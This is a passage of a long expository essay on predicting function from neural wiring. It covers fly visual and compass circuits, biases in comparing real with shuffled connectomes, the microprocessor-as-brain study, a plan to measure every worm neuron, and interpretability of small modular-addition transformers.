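Some evidence supports the Dm3 prediction. *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, simulated the Dm3 and TmY circuit with connection strengths taken from FlyWire. All six simulated cell types preferred particular orientations, and Dm3's simulated responses closely resembled calcium recordings that Heng Wu made from flies in the Clark Lab.

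The conference abstract *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025) reports a broader test, comparing predictions from the wiring with recordings from more than 90 types of visual cell. The wiring accurately predicted which orientations, directions of motion and colors the cells prefer. The spread of a cell's branches did not predict how large an area it responds to. This doesn't contradict Seung's method, which used the positions of the synapses rather than the spread of the branches. The branches of his Dm3 cells also reached well beyond their main inputs.

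Currier's other findings are a bigger problem for simulations. Adding up a cell's inputs, each weighted by the strength of its connection, described the cell's response poorly, although flyvis and most other models do something close to this. A cell's strong inputs tended to resemble one another and had more influence than their share of the synapses would suggest. Cells that responded alike tended to have similar wiring, but the reverse was not always true. A published version, *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025), covers 43 cell types and again predicted orientation tuning accurately.

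Garner, Kind and colleagues also used the wiring to predict which parts of the view activate two types of cells that carry visual information toward the fly's navigation center (*Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, 2024). Calcium imaging results matched their predictions.

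## How the fly keeps its heading and learns odors

Modelers often argue that a circuit's wiring matters because a simulation with the real connections does better than one with shuffled connections. Dhiman's tests of the motion circuit showed that this advantage can come from an unfair comparison. In the brain circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing, the real wiring does better than shuffled versions in most fair comparisons. Part of the wiring in the circuit that learns which odors come with reward or punishment does better or worse than shuffled versions depending on a quantity that the connectome does not record.

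### A compass made of a ring of cells

Theorists worked out how a brain could store a heading long before anyone mapped a circuit that does it. In *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues (1994) built a model for rats based on attractors, which are states that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. A ring attractor has a circle of these states, one for each heading.

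Each cell in the ring responds most when the animal faces a particular direction. Cells that prefer similar headings excite one another, and cells that prefer very different headings inhibit one another. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the connection between cells *j* and *k* as

connection = *J*(I) + *J*(E) × cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

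Here θ is a cell's preferred heading, *J*(E) sets the strength of the local excitation, and *J*(I) is a negative number that sets the overall inhibition. If *J*(E) is 4 and *J*(I) is −1, two cells with the same preferred heading have a connection strength of +3, cells 90 degrees apart have −1, and cells on opposite sides of the ring have −5. Active neighbors therefore excite each other and silence the other cells, which leaves a single bump of activity whose position marks the heading. The bump can persist without any input. When the animal turns, two other sets of cells push the bump around the ring, one in each direction.

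In the fly, the ring is physical. The ellipsoid body, a donut-shaped part of the brain's central complex, contains EPG neurons, or compass neurons, each covering one wedge of the donut. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*, a review, describes how Seelig and Jayaraman found the bump in 2015. They held a fly's head still while it walked on a floating ball, and the ball's movements turned a picture on screens around the fly. A bump of activity about five or six of the 16 wedges wide followed the fly's heading and persisted in darkness. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* then traced how neurons that carry the fly's turning speed move the bump.

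Another experiment tested whether the ring can hold two headings at once. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reports that when Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to create a second, artificial bump, the original died down. A ring attractor should behave this way because its active cells inhibit the rest of the ring.

Most models of the circuit still relied on guesses about how its cells connect. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, replaced these guesses with data on about 3,000 neurons from the hemibrain. They found that the compass neurons belong to a looping network that resembles a ring attractor. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* had also reported the core components of a ring attractor in the fly, and some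 features that nobody had predicted.

The connectome differs from the models in places. According to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, several models had assumed that the bump persists because compass neurons and PEG cells excite each other. In the connectome, the connections from PEG cells back to compass neurons are very weak, and compass neurons excite one another directly instead. Much of the inhibition comes from Δ7 cells, which act most strongly on the compass neurons opposite the bump.

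Mineault reasonably cites the compass as an example of wiring that captures function, but theorists had proposed the mechanism and recordings had shown the bump of activity before the connectome was available. The connectome then confirmed the general design and showed which cells carry it out.

### How finely the compass must be tuned

A ring attractor works only if excitation and inhibition balance almost exactly. The reason is easier to see in a simpler network that stores a number by multiplying it by a fixed factor at every time step. If the factor is 1, the number never changes. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.99 leaves only 37% of the number, and a factor of 1.01 makes it 2.7 times as large.

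Theorists also expected the bump in a small network to slide toward a few favored headings. Noorman and colleagues proved that a small ring can avoid this, but only at certain exact strengths of excitation, *J*(E). For a ring of six cells, these are 12, 4 and 2.4. At values in between, the bump drifts. The fly has few compass neurons, yet when Noorman and colleagues recorded from flies walking in darkness, the bump showed no sign of sliding toward favored headings when the flies stood still.

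Modelers have to estimate these strengths themselves. Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025), in *From Synapses to Dynamics*, started with the raw synapse counts, which are much less regular than those of an ideal ring, and estimated the unknown properties for each cell type rather than each neuron. The resulting network holds a bump of activity and moves it correctly as the simulated fly turns. Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, found that rescaling the connections of each cell type can compensate for the irregularities. Together these results are good evidence that the fly's wiring needs only a few added numbers to work as a compass.

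But the numbers that work for one map may not work for another. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, compared nine versions of the compass wiring. Four came from different flies, and the other five were alternative reconstructions of three of those flies, differing only in the synapse-detection software, the proofreading or the filtering of weak connections.

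One study measured how differently two wiring maps connect cells at each angle around the ring, on a scale where 0 means identical. The two most similar flies differed by 0.108. Changing the synapse detector for a single fly produced a difference of 0.084 to 0.090, about 80% as large. Two proofreading releases of the BANC map differed by 0.104, though two releases of the male map did not differ at all in this circuit. Only one pair of flies had data processed with similar software, so nobody can yet say how much of the difference between flies is biological.

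Yad and Nabila then trained a simulated network with each fly's wiring to remember a heading. After 40 time steps, the networks were off by at most 1.6 degrees. When the researchers made every connection 1% stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. Moving a trained network's settings onto another fly's wiring produced errors of 82 to 92 degrees, close to the 90 degrees that random guessing gives.

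Training with random noise made the networks less fragile, but also less precise. Yad and Nabila moved these sturdier networks between versions of the wiring and then allowed themselves to readjust about 30 numbers, one for each cell type:

| Difference between the two wirings | Error before readjusting | Error after readjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of weak connections, same fly | 45° | 8° |
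| Synapse detector, same fly | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

Each fly has a working compass, so these failures don't mean that one fly's compass is incompatible with another's. A living brain probably doesn't hold every synapse steady to within 1%, and flies must therefore tolerate or correct errors in some way that the models don't. Yad and Nabila suggest that they do so through plasticity or feedback from other circuits. Landmarks also help. In recordings from 15 flies, the mean squared mismatch between bump and heading after 40 seconds was about eight times larger in darkness than with a bright visual cue.

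A model trained on one reconstruction may be fitted partly to that reconstruction's errors. A modeler can check for this by changing all the weights by 1% and testing the model on a second version of the same circuit.

### How flies learn odors

The mushroom body, a pair of structures in the fly's brain, stores associations between odors and their consequences. Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020) published a connectome of the adult mushroom body. Each odor activates only a small fraction of the mushroom body's main cells, the Kenyon cells. Kenyon cells connect to a much smaller group of output neurons, which push the fly toward an odor or away from it.

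Flies learn which odors to approach or avoid through dopamine neurons. One group of these neurons responds to reward and another to punishment, and each releases dopamine onto particular sections of the mushroom body. If dopamine arrives in a section while a Kenyon cell is active, the synapses from that cell onto the section's output neurons get weaker. When a fly gets a shock while smelling an odor, dopamine weakens the connections from the Kenyon cells that respond to that odor to output neurons that promote approach. The next time the fly smells the odor, the output neurons that promote avoidance have a stronger influence, so the fly tends to avoid it.

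The connectome shows which dopamine neurons reach which output neurons, but not how fast the synapses weaken or how many Kenyon cells respond to an odor. In the November 2026 preprint *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu built a model from FlyWire's synapse counts and varied seven such unmeasured quantities. The model contains 5,177 Kenyon cells, 96 output neurons and 323 dopamine neurons, of which 307 signal reward and 16 punishment. The simulated fly learns 60 odors in sequence, each paired at random with reward or punishment. Its score is the share it still gets right at the end, and guessing would score 0.5.

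### Three ways to compare real and shuffled wiring

Liu compares the real wiring with null wirings in three ways, which differ in how the modeler chooses the unmeasured quantities.

- **P1:** Keep the settings at which the model with the real wiring works, and use the same settings for the null.
- **P2:** Find the best settings for each wiring separately, then compare the two at their best.
- **P3:** Do the same as in P2, but allow only settings that agree with independent measurements of the animal.

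Liu describes P1 as current practice, and it tends to favor the real wiring. An invented example shows why. Suppose there are only two possible settings, and the two wirings score as follows:

| | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Setting B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Neither wiring is better overall, but a modeler who adjusts the settings until the real wiring works will choose A and report that the real wiring scores 0.4 higher. Under P2, each wiring is tested at its best setting, and the difference is zero. If an experiment then shows that the animal is at setting B, the difference under P3 is −0.4. That result should make the modeler suspect the model, because the real wiring barely works at B, yet the animal can do the task.

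Liu also derives the size of the bias. If the two wirings are equally good overall, their scores follow a bell curve, and the modeler selects settings by the real wiring's score, the expected false advantage is

bias = σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

where σ is how much scores vary between settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ grows as fewer settings pass the test. It is about 0.8 if half of them pass and 1.8 if a tenth do. The bias disappears if both wirings respond to the settings in exactly the same way.

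To measure the bias directly, Liu labeled one shuffled wiring "real" and compared it with others shuffled in the same way. On average, P1 gave the mislabeled wiring an advantage in all six kinds of shuffle. The advantage was about 0.016 in the mushroom body, but 0.18 for one shuffle of the compass.

Liu ran an even clearer test in the motion model flyvis by rotating the pattern of every cell's inputs by 180 degrees. The rotated network would respond as if the scene were rotated, so its best possible error is at most about 0.07 higher than the real network's. Yet with settings and a decoder trained on the real wiring, its error was 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the real network. The error was 5.74 for a network whose synapse counts Liu had scrambled across positions, which destroys the cells' input patterns. P1 therefore ranked a nearly equivalent wiring below a damaged one. The order stayed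 the same after 20,000 more training steps, so giving a null some extra training does not necessarily make the comparison fair.

### Claims that survived

The separation of reward and punishment dopamine passed all three tests. Liu rewired the dopamine neurons to send the two signals to the wrong sections. The real wiring beat these nulls by 0.22 under P1, 0.40 under P2 and 0.22 under P3, and no setting favored the null. This result is solid but not very surprising, since the model learns by sending the two signals to different output neurons.

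The compass also did well. Liu simulated 155 of its neurons at 400 settings and tested whether a bump of activity survived in darkness. It did at 42% of the settings with the real wiring and at none with either of two thorough rewirings. Liu also tried two more targeted shuffles. The bump survived at 10% of settings when only the connections with PEN cells, which shift the bump, were shuffled, and at 5% when only the outputs of the Δ7 cells were. With each wiring at its best settings, the real compass scored 0.88 for memory, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for these two shuffles and less than 0.29 for the rewirings. No independent measurement restricted the settings, so P3 has not been tested on the compass.

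These results apply to models in which a few settings cover the whole circuit. In earlier work that Yad and Nabila describe, Yad trained rate networks with the male fly's compass wiring and with shuffled versions of it. The real wiring held a heading better than 24 of 30 shuffled networks in which every neuron kept its numbers of inputs and outputs, which is not enough to establish an advantage. Shuffled networks could also store headings, but their activity traced a distorted loop instead of a round ring. Whether a compass needs the fly's wiring depends on how freely its cells' properties can vary, because training can make up for much of what the shuffling destroyed if every neuron can be tuned separately.

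Other parts of the mushroom body made little difference. Shuffling which odor-carrying neurons connect to which Kenyon cells had no clear effect at 99% of settings, as expected if those connections are largely random. But Liu tested only how well the model remembers odors, and cites evidence that these connections affect how flies group odors into categories.

### A result that reversed

There is mixed evidence that the specific connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons matter. Liu shuffled which Kenyon cell had which outputs, and the real wiring outperformed the shuffled versions by 0.09 under both P1 and P2 but did worse by 0.09 under P3.

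The reversal comes from a single quantity, the share of α′β′ cells among the Kenyon cells that respond to an odor. The α′β′ cells are one of three main subtypes and make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. In the model, their outputs are less useful for learning than those of the other subtypes, though Liu can't explain why. The real wiring therefore does worse as their share rises. The shuffled wirings are unaffected because shuffling mixes the outputs of all the subtypes.

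Earlier experiments had found that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. P3 allows only settings above that share, but the model with the real wiring learned well at just 26 of these 105 settings. A modeler who adjusted the settings until the model learned would usually end up below 17.7%, where the real wiring has the advantage. P2 doesn't prevent this, since the best settings for the real wiring may not occur in any fly.

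Liu wrote down predictions, then repeated the test with new settings and new shuffles, and found the same reversal. The P3 result in that run was −0.07, though the model learned well at only 11 of the settings above 17.7%. Liu also tried a model without differences in excitability between subtypes. Only 2% to 8% of its active cells were α′β′, and the real wiring did better under both P1 and P2, so leaving out a difference between cells can give the real wiring a misleading advantage even without any tuning.

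Brain imaging by Chan and colleagues, which Liu cites, gives a better estimate of the α′β′ share of active cells. An average odor activated about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells. With FlyWire's counts of 917, 1,771 and 2,489 cells, this means about 275, 177 and 174 active cells, so α′β′ cells make up about 44% of the active cells.

At shares around 44%, the model with the real wiring hardly learns. It scored 0.51, almost exactly chance, and met Liu's standard for learning at only one of 120 settings, while the shuffled versions met it at about a third of them. Real flies learn odors with this wiring, so it is more likely that the model is wrong than that the fly's wiring is worse than a random one. The model may lack feedback that acts differently on each subtype, assign the wrong meaning to the α′β′ outputs, or use a task unlike the conditions in which the flies were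 imaged.

So neither the +0.09 nor the −0.09 shows whether the real output wiring helps a fly learn. To find out, someone would first have to build a model that learns with the measured mix of cells, then compare real and shuffled wiring in it.

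## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Models of the mushroom body can fail because nobody has measured everything the wiring diagram leaves out. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a computer chip whose every transistor and wire is known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated such a chip exactly and analyzed it with methods neuroscientists commonly use on brains. They found many patterns, but these did not lead them to the chip's design, which most computer science students learn as undergraduates.

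### A complete map of a chip

The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. The 6502 consists of transistors, tiny switches in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others.

A team called Visual6502 had already mapped the chip, much as biologists map a brain. They dissolved the casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the chip in 72 tiles under a light microscope, and traced the transistors and wires with software and by hand. The resulting list of parts and connections, called a netlist, contains 3,510 switching transistors and 1,018 others that hold a wire at a high voltage until a switch connects it to ground.

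Every transistor follows the same known rule, so the netlist is enough to simulate the chip exactly, without the guesses about the sign and gain of connections that a connectome requires. The simulator gives the voltage of every wire and the state of every transistor at each moment.

Jonas and Kording used *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's three "behaviors" and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they recorded only the games starting up.

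The researchers also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. A processor repeats a cycle in which it reads an instruction from memory and a part called the decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on other parts. The arithmetic unit might then add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores of one byte each, and put the result in a register or in memory. Each part is made of smaller parts. The adder consists of one-bit adders, each one-bit adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

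### What the methods found

| Method | Result | Comparison with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors into types by their connections | Several types in a region with three registers, including transistors that hold a bit and others that invert a signal | Some types match real roles, but the chip has only one physical type of switch |
| Disable transistors one at a time | 1,560 needed for all three games, 200 for two, 186 for one, 1,565 for none | No transistor is specialized for a game |
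| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relationships for a few transistors | None of the five examples is directly related to the pixel's brightness |
| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak between most pairs, but the group is far from independent | Resembles brain data, although transistors interact very simply |
| Average the activity of whole regions | Rhythms that differ between regions | By-products of the computation |
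| Test which regions' activity predicts that of others | Some true links, one false one and one missed | A rough and partly wrong picture of how signals flow |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Real signals, but they don't explain the processing |

For the brightness test, Jonas and Kording counted a "spike" each time a transistor switched on, then plotted its spike rate against brightness to get what neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Some of the curves would look convincing in a paper about the visual system. They probably arose because both the display and the chip's computations change from one stage of a game to the next.

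The test of influence between regions was Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal's future beyond what that signal's own past provides. It correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly linked two independent halves of the decoder.

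The last method came closest to revealing the chip's design because it picked up the clock and the read-write signal, which are important. But Jonas and Kording recognized them by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose meaning they already knew. Without that knowledge, they would not have known what the patterns represented.

### Why there is no *Donkey Kong* transistor

Jonas and Kording disabled individual transistors by forcing them to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Each of 186 transistors, when disabled, made exactly one game fail. A biologist who interpreted this result like a lesion study in an animal might conclude that some transistors are for *Donkey Kong* and others for *Pitfall*.

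An invented example shows what is wrong with that conclusion. Suppose forcing one transistor on makes the adder always carry a 1 from the lower four bits of a number to the upper four. The sum 9 + 8 still comes out as 17 because it needs that carry, but 2 + 3 comes out as 21. If only *Donkey Kong* happens to do a sum like 2 + 3 before its first frame, only *Donkey Kong* fails, even though every game uses the adder. A fourth game might fail too.

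The chip doesn't contain the instructions that make *Donkey Kong* different from *Pitfall*; it reads them from memory. The test would also count a transistor as unneeded if a game used it only after the first frame, so the 1,565 "unneeded" transistors probably include many that the games need later.

Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. This may partly explain why ablation worked so well for the worm's touch response. Stroking the worm near its head sets off one short reflex, and Chalfie and colleagues could test whether each cell was necessary for it.

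### How much the failure proves

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas says of the chip that "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level". This makes the test possible, because anyone can compare the results with the chip's known design. But Jonas and Kording compared them informally, judging for themselves how far each result fell short, without a score for how much of the design a method had recovered.

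*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter standard, defining reverse engineering as a summary of a computation that is both faithful and concise. The simulator is perfectly faithful but fails this standard because it tracks thousands of transistors. The description "this part adds two numbers" is concise, and it is faithful if the part does so for all inputs.

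Jonas and Kording showed that a set of standard methods, applied in the standard way to complete data, did not recover a known design, though other methods might. Some readers took the study to prove more than that. *The Economist* put neuroscience's "faulty" toolkit on its cover, according to the blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017). *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) uses the chip as its main example of the gap between mapping a structure and explaining its function, and says that even complete connectivity fails to recover the chip's design. But Jonas and Kording ran their connectivity analysis on only one region of the chip, and they call the netlist the "first crucial step" toward the simulation.

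The most common objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. A comment on Slashdot, a technology site, quotes the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux as saying that the 6502 "is about as different from a brain as it could be". Jonas and Kording agree that the differences are large. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, behave partly at random, and evolved rather than being designed. But Jonas and Kording argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyze, since it is small, has one type of part and never behaves at random.

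This reply is good for methods such as Granger causality, which would hardly work better on a noisier system, but weaker for tuning curves and lesions. A processor is general-purpose and uses the same adder for every game, whereas some circuits in animals have a single function. The T4 cells in the fly's eye, for example, always detect motion, and recording their responses to moving edges revealed this. The worm's AIB neuron, which takes part in several behaviors, is probably more like the adder.

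Jonas and Kording had complete data about the chip's state, but they concede that three games starting up are only a small sample of what it can do. They suggest it may become possible to run simpler, custom programs that separate the chip's operations, though biologists can't yet do the same with an animal.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also argues that a better theory would have helped, because someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can look for them. In biology, the researchers who mapped the fly's compass knew what to look for from the theory of ring attractors.

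Finally, engineers can read much of a chip's function from its wiring, using knowledge that none of the seven methods includes. Suppose a wire stays at high voltage unless two switches, one after the other, connect it to ground. It drops only if both switches are on:

| Switch A | Switch B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | High |
| On | Off | High |
| Off | On | High |
| On | On | Low |

Engineers call this a NAND gate. Once they have found the gates, they can replace each one with its truth table and look for familiar combinations, such as the one-bit adder. This works because they know exactly what a switch does and because designers reuse a small number of standard circuits. Biologists don't know the exact behavior of most neurons, and nobody knows how many standard circuits a brain has.

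### A plan to measure every neuron

Kording later helped propose a way to close the first of these gaps. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023, since revised), Haspel, Boyden and colleagues say they want to measure the input-output function of every neuron in the worm. This function describes how a neuron's activity depends on the activity of all the cells that affect it, whether through synapses, gap junctions or neuropeptides. They would then combine the functions and connect them to a simulated body in a simulated world.

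In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) compare simulating a brain from its neurons to simulating a microprocessor "from transistors up". But transistors come in few types, while neurons have many properties that researchers have to measure.

In the 2023 version of the plan, each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making a light-sensitive protein, so a typical worm has about two neurons that light can activate. Researchers would switch these on and record the activity of the others. They would also use a drug to slightly quiet the whole nervous system, so that signals travel less far from cell to cell. This addresses a weakness of the signal propagation map by Randi and colleagues, which mixes direct and indirect effects.

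Haspel and colleagues estimate how much recording this requires with a simple formula:

time = *c*² × *K* × 10 seconds

Their guess for a neuron with one input is ten seconds. *K* is the number of terms needed to describe how a neuron combines its inputs. The factor *c* accounts for inputs that rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which one drives the cell. Random stimulation breaks up these patterns, and the estimate uses 3 as the worst-case value of *c*.

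| How a neuron combines its inputs | *K* | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| Each input acts separately | 30 | 45 minutes |
| Any two inputs can interact | 1,000 | 25 hours |
| Working estimate by Haspel and colleagues | 10,000 | 250 hours |
| Many groups of three interact | 100,000 | 2,500 hours |

The paper gives the working estimate as 250 days, but 900,000 seconds is 250 hours, or a little over ten days. Recording for that long would take 900 worms at 1,000 seconds each. The true value of *K* is unknown, and the first row is certainly too optimistic for some cells, such as the interneuron AIA, which responds to one input only when others are quiet.

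In practice the project would be far bigger. Haspel has estimated that it could take up to ten years, tens of millions of dollars and 100,000 to 200,000 worms. In *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Kording proposes an organization to do the work. He argues that the project is too large for one laboratory, too complex for a loose collaboration and not profitable enough for a company.

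To succeed, the model would have to reproduce the worm's crawling, feeding, egg laying, defecation and mating, and respond to stimulation as a real worm does. Hundreds of simulated worms should also differ from one another about as much as hundreds of real ones. These criteria leave out learning, which takes too long to fit into the experiments.

### What has happened since

Biologists can now stimulate and record most of the worm's head neurons, but Haspel and colleagues note that such experiments have so far measured only average, linear effects of one neuron on another. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a large increase in the scale and precision of these experiments. Boyden and Körding wrote in October 2025 that the existing datasets were still too small to model the whole worm. The wiring, molecules and activity also came from different animals. The two researchers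 want to stimulate and record a worm's neurons, then map the wiring and key molecules of the same worm.

Any schedule is open to doubt. According to the online post *Whole Brain Emulation*, a researcher known as davidad once gave a 76% chance of a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by June 2014, and 99.8% by 2020. Haspel and colleagues blame earlier failures, including OpenWorm's, on missing data. They argue that, because of degeneracy, no one can work out from behavior alone how neurons affect each other. That diagnosis is fair, and it is why their plan relies on stimulation.

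If the plan succeeds, biologists will have a simulation of the worm that they can run, record and damage at will, roughly what Jonas and Kording had for the chip at the start. Haspel and colleagues call prediction "only the first step" and hope that experiments on the simulation will then connect neural activity to concepts such as memory and decision-making. The methods that Jonas and Kording tried would probably not be enough for this. But researchers could control every input to a simulated worm and study one function at a time, which Jonas and Kording thought would have made their own lesions far more informative.

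## Artificial networks in which every weight is known

Haspel and colleagues expect to need years of experiments to measure how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs. People who study artificial neural networks have this information from the start. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. Anyone with the weights can therefore run the network on any input and record its activations (the value of every neuron at every step). The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argued in 2022 that this makes artificial networks good for testing the tools that neuroscientists use on brains, much as Jonas and Kording tested them on a chip.

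Nobody designs the algorithm inside a trained network, so there is no design to compare the results with, as there is for a chip. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers are good, and people then have to work out how it produces them. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to do this, has had its clearest successes with small networks trained on a single arithmetic task.

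### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network does modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their network adds numbers modulo 113 instead of 12. It is a one-layer transformer, a simple version of the type of network behind today's language models, with more than 200,000 weights.

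The network represents each number as an angle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then adds *a* and *b* in three steps:

1. It turns *a* into a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), and does the same with *b*.
2. It combines the two points into the point for their sum, using the standard identities
cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* × cos *wb* − sin *wa* × sin *wb*
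sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* × cos *wb* + cos *wa* × sin *wb*
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single frequency would separate the answers badly. With *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbor 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbor about −2.

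Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the weights that turn each number into activations. When they broke these weights down into waves, only six frequencies were more than negligible, and the rest of the network used five of them. The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 1.4 million in total, and those five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the scores.

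They then replaced parts of the network with formulas to see whether it still worked. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the part of the output that the explanation leaves out was making the network slightly worse.

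This account also helped explain grokking, a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. The network quickly memorized the 30% of pairs used for training, but its accuracy on the other pairs jumped only after about 10,000 rounds of training. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had built most of the algorithm before the jump, which came while training was removing the memorized answers.

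This explanation is about as good as any we have of a trained network. It fits in a few lines and correctly predicts what happens when someone removes a part. But finding it took a great deal of manual work on one simple task, and Nanda and colleagues could not use it to predict when the jump would come.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

Similar networks do not always learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which controls how much information passes from each input, and the other had constant attention. Both placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary one then used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, but the one with constant attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

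The Clock multiplies values that come from *a* by values that come from *b*, which attention can do. Without attention, the network has to rely on neurons that add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. These neurons can easily compute an absolute value, which is enough to carry out the Pizza.

The Pizza averages the two points and computes the answer from the average's position inside the circle. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint is close to the center, at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock, which is the correct sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The pair 1 and 7 and the pair 2 and 8 both average to the exact center, although their sums differ.

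The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a candidate answer *c*:

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)
Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor shrinks toward zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle, so the Pizza's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because two numbers on opposite sides of one circle can be close together on another. The ordinary network got every sum right with three circles.

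When the strength of attention or the width of the network changed gradually, the learned algorithm switched abruptly from one to the other. Some networks used neither algorithm and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

A researcher who had looked only for circles would have found them in both networks and probably concluded that both used the Clock. The two networks are a clear case of degeneracy outside the brain. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, whether two networks "do the same thing" depends partly on how detailed the description is.

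### Several explanations for one network

Clock and Pizza networks at least have different weights. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network with fixed weights has only one explanation. They trained networks to compute simple true-or-false functions and kept them so small that a computer could check every candidate explanation against the usual standards of the field. They found that:

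- several different circuits inside one network could reproduce its behavior
- one circuit could have several interpretations
- several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects
- one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

The NAND gate from the microprocessor shows that one circuit can have two interpretations. Its output is low only when both of its switches are on. If "on" and "high" mean true, the gate computes "not both". If "off" and "low" mean true, it computes "neither". An engineer can look up which convention the chip's designers used. In a trained network, people choose what the inputs and outputs mean, but not what the neurons in between mean.

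The result shows that more than one explanation can pass the field's usual tests, but the networks were tiny, so it leaves open how many explanations a larger network allows. Having several explanations matters little to someone who only wants to control the network, provided they all predict the same result for every change to it. If they agree on everything tested so far but differ elsewhere, the researcher might rely on the wrong one.

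### Where full understanding runs out

Turning an explanation into a proof can make it stricter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest number in a list. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked.

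The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, applies a similar idea to networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, an explanation has to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure instead of from examples. ARC checks whether this estimate is as accurate as one obtained by testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. For "full understanding", ARC sets a harder test that counts the surprising facts about the weights that the explanation had to check. This count should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

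ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Length of list | Network's accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding, though less certain |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Roles of a few neurons, no adequate estimate of accuracy |

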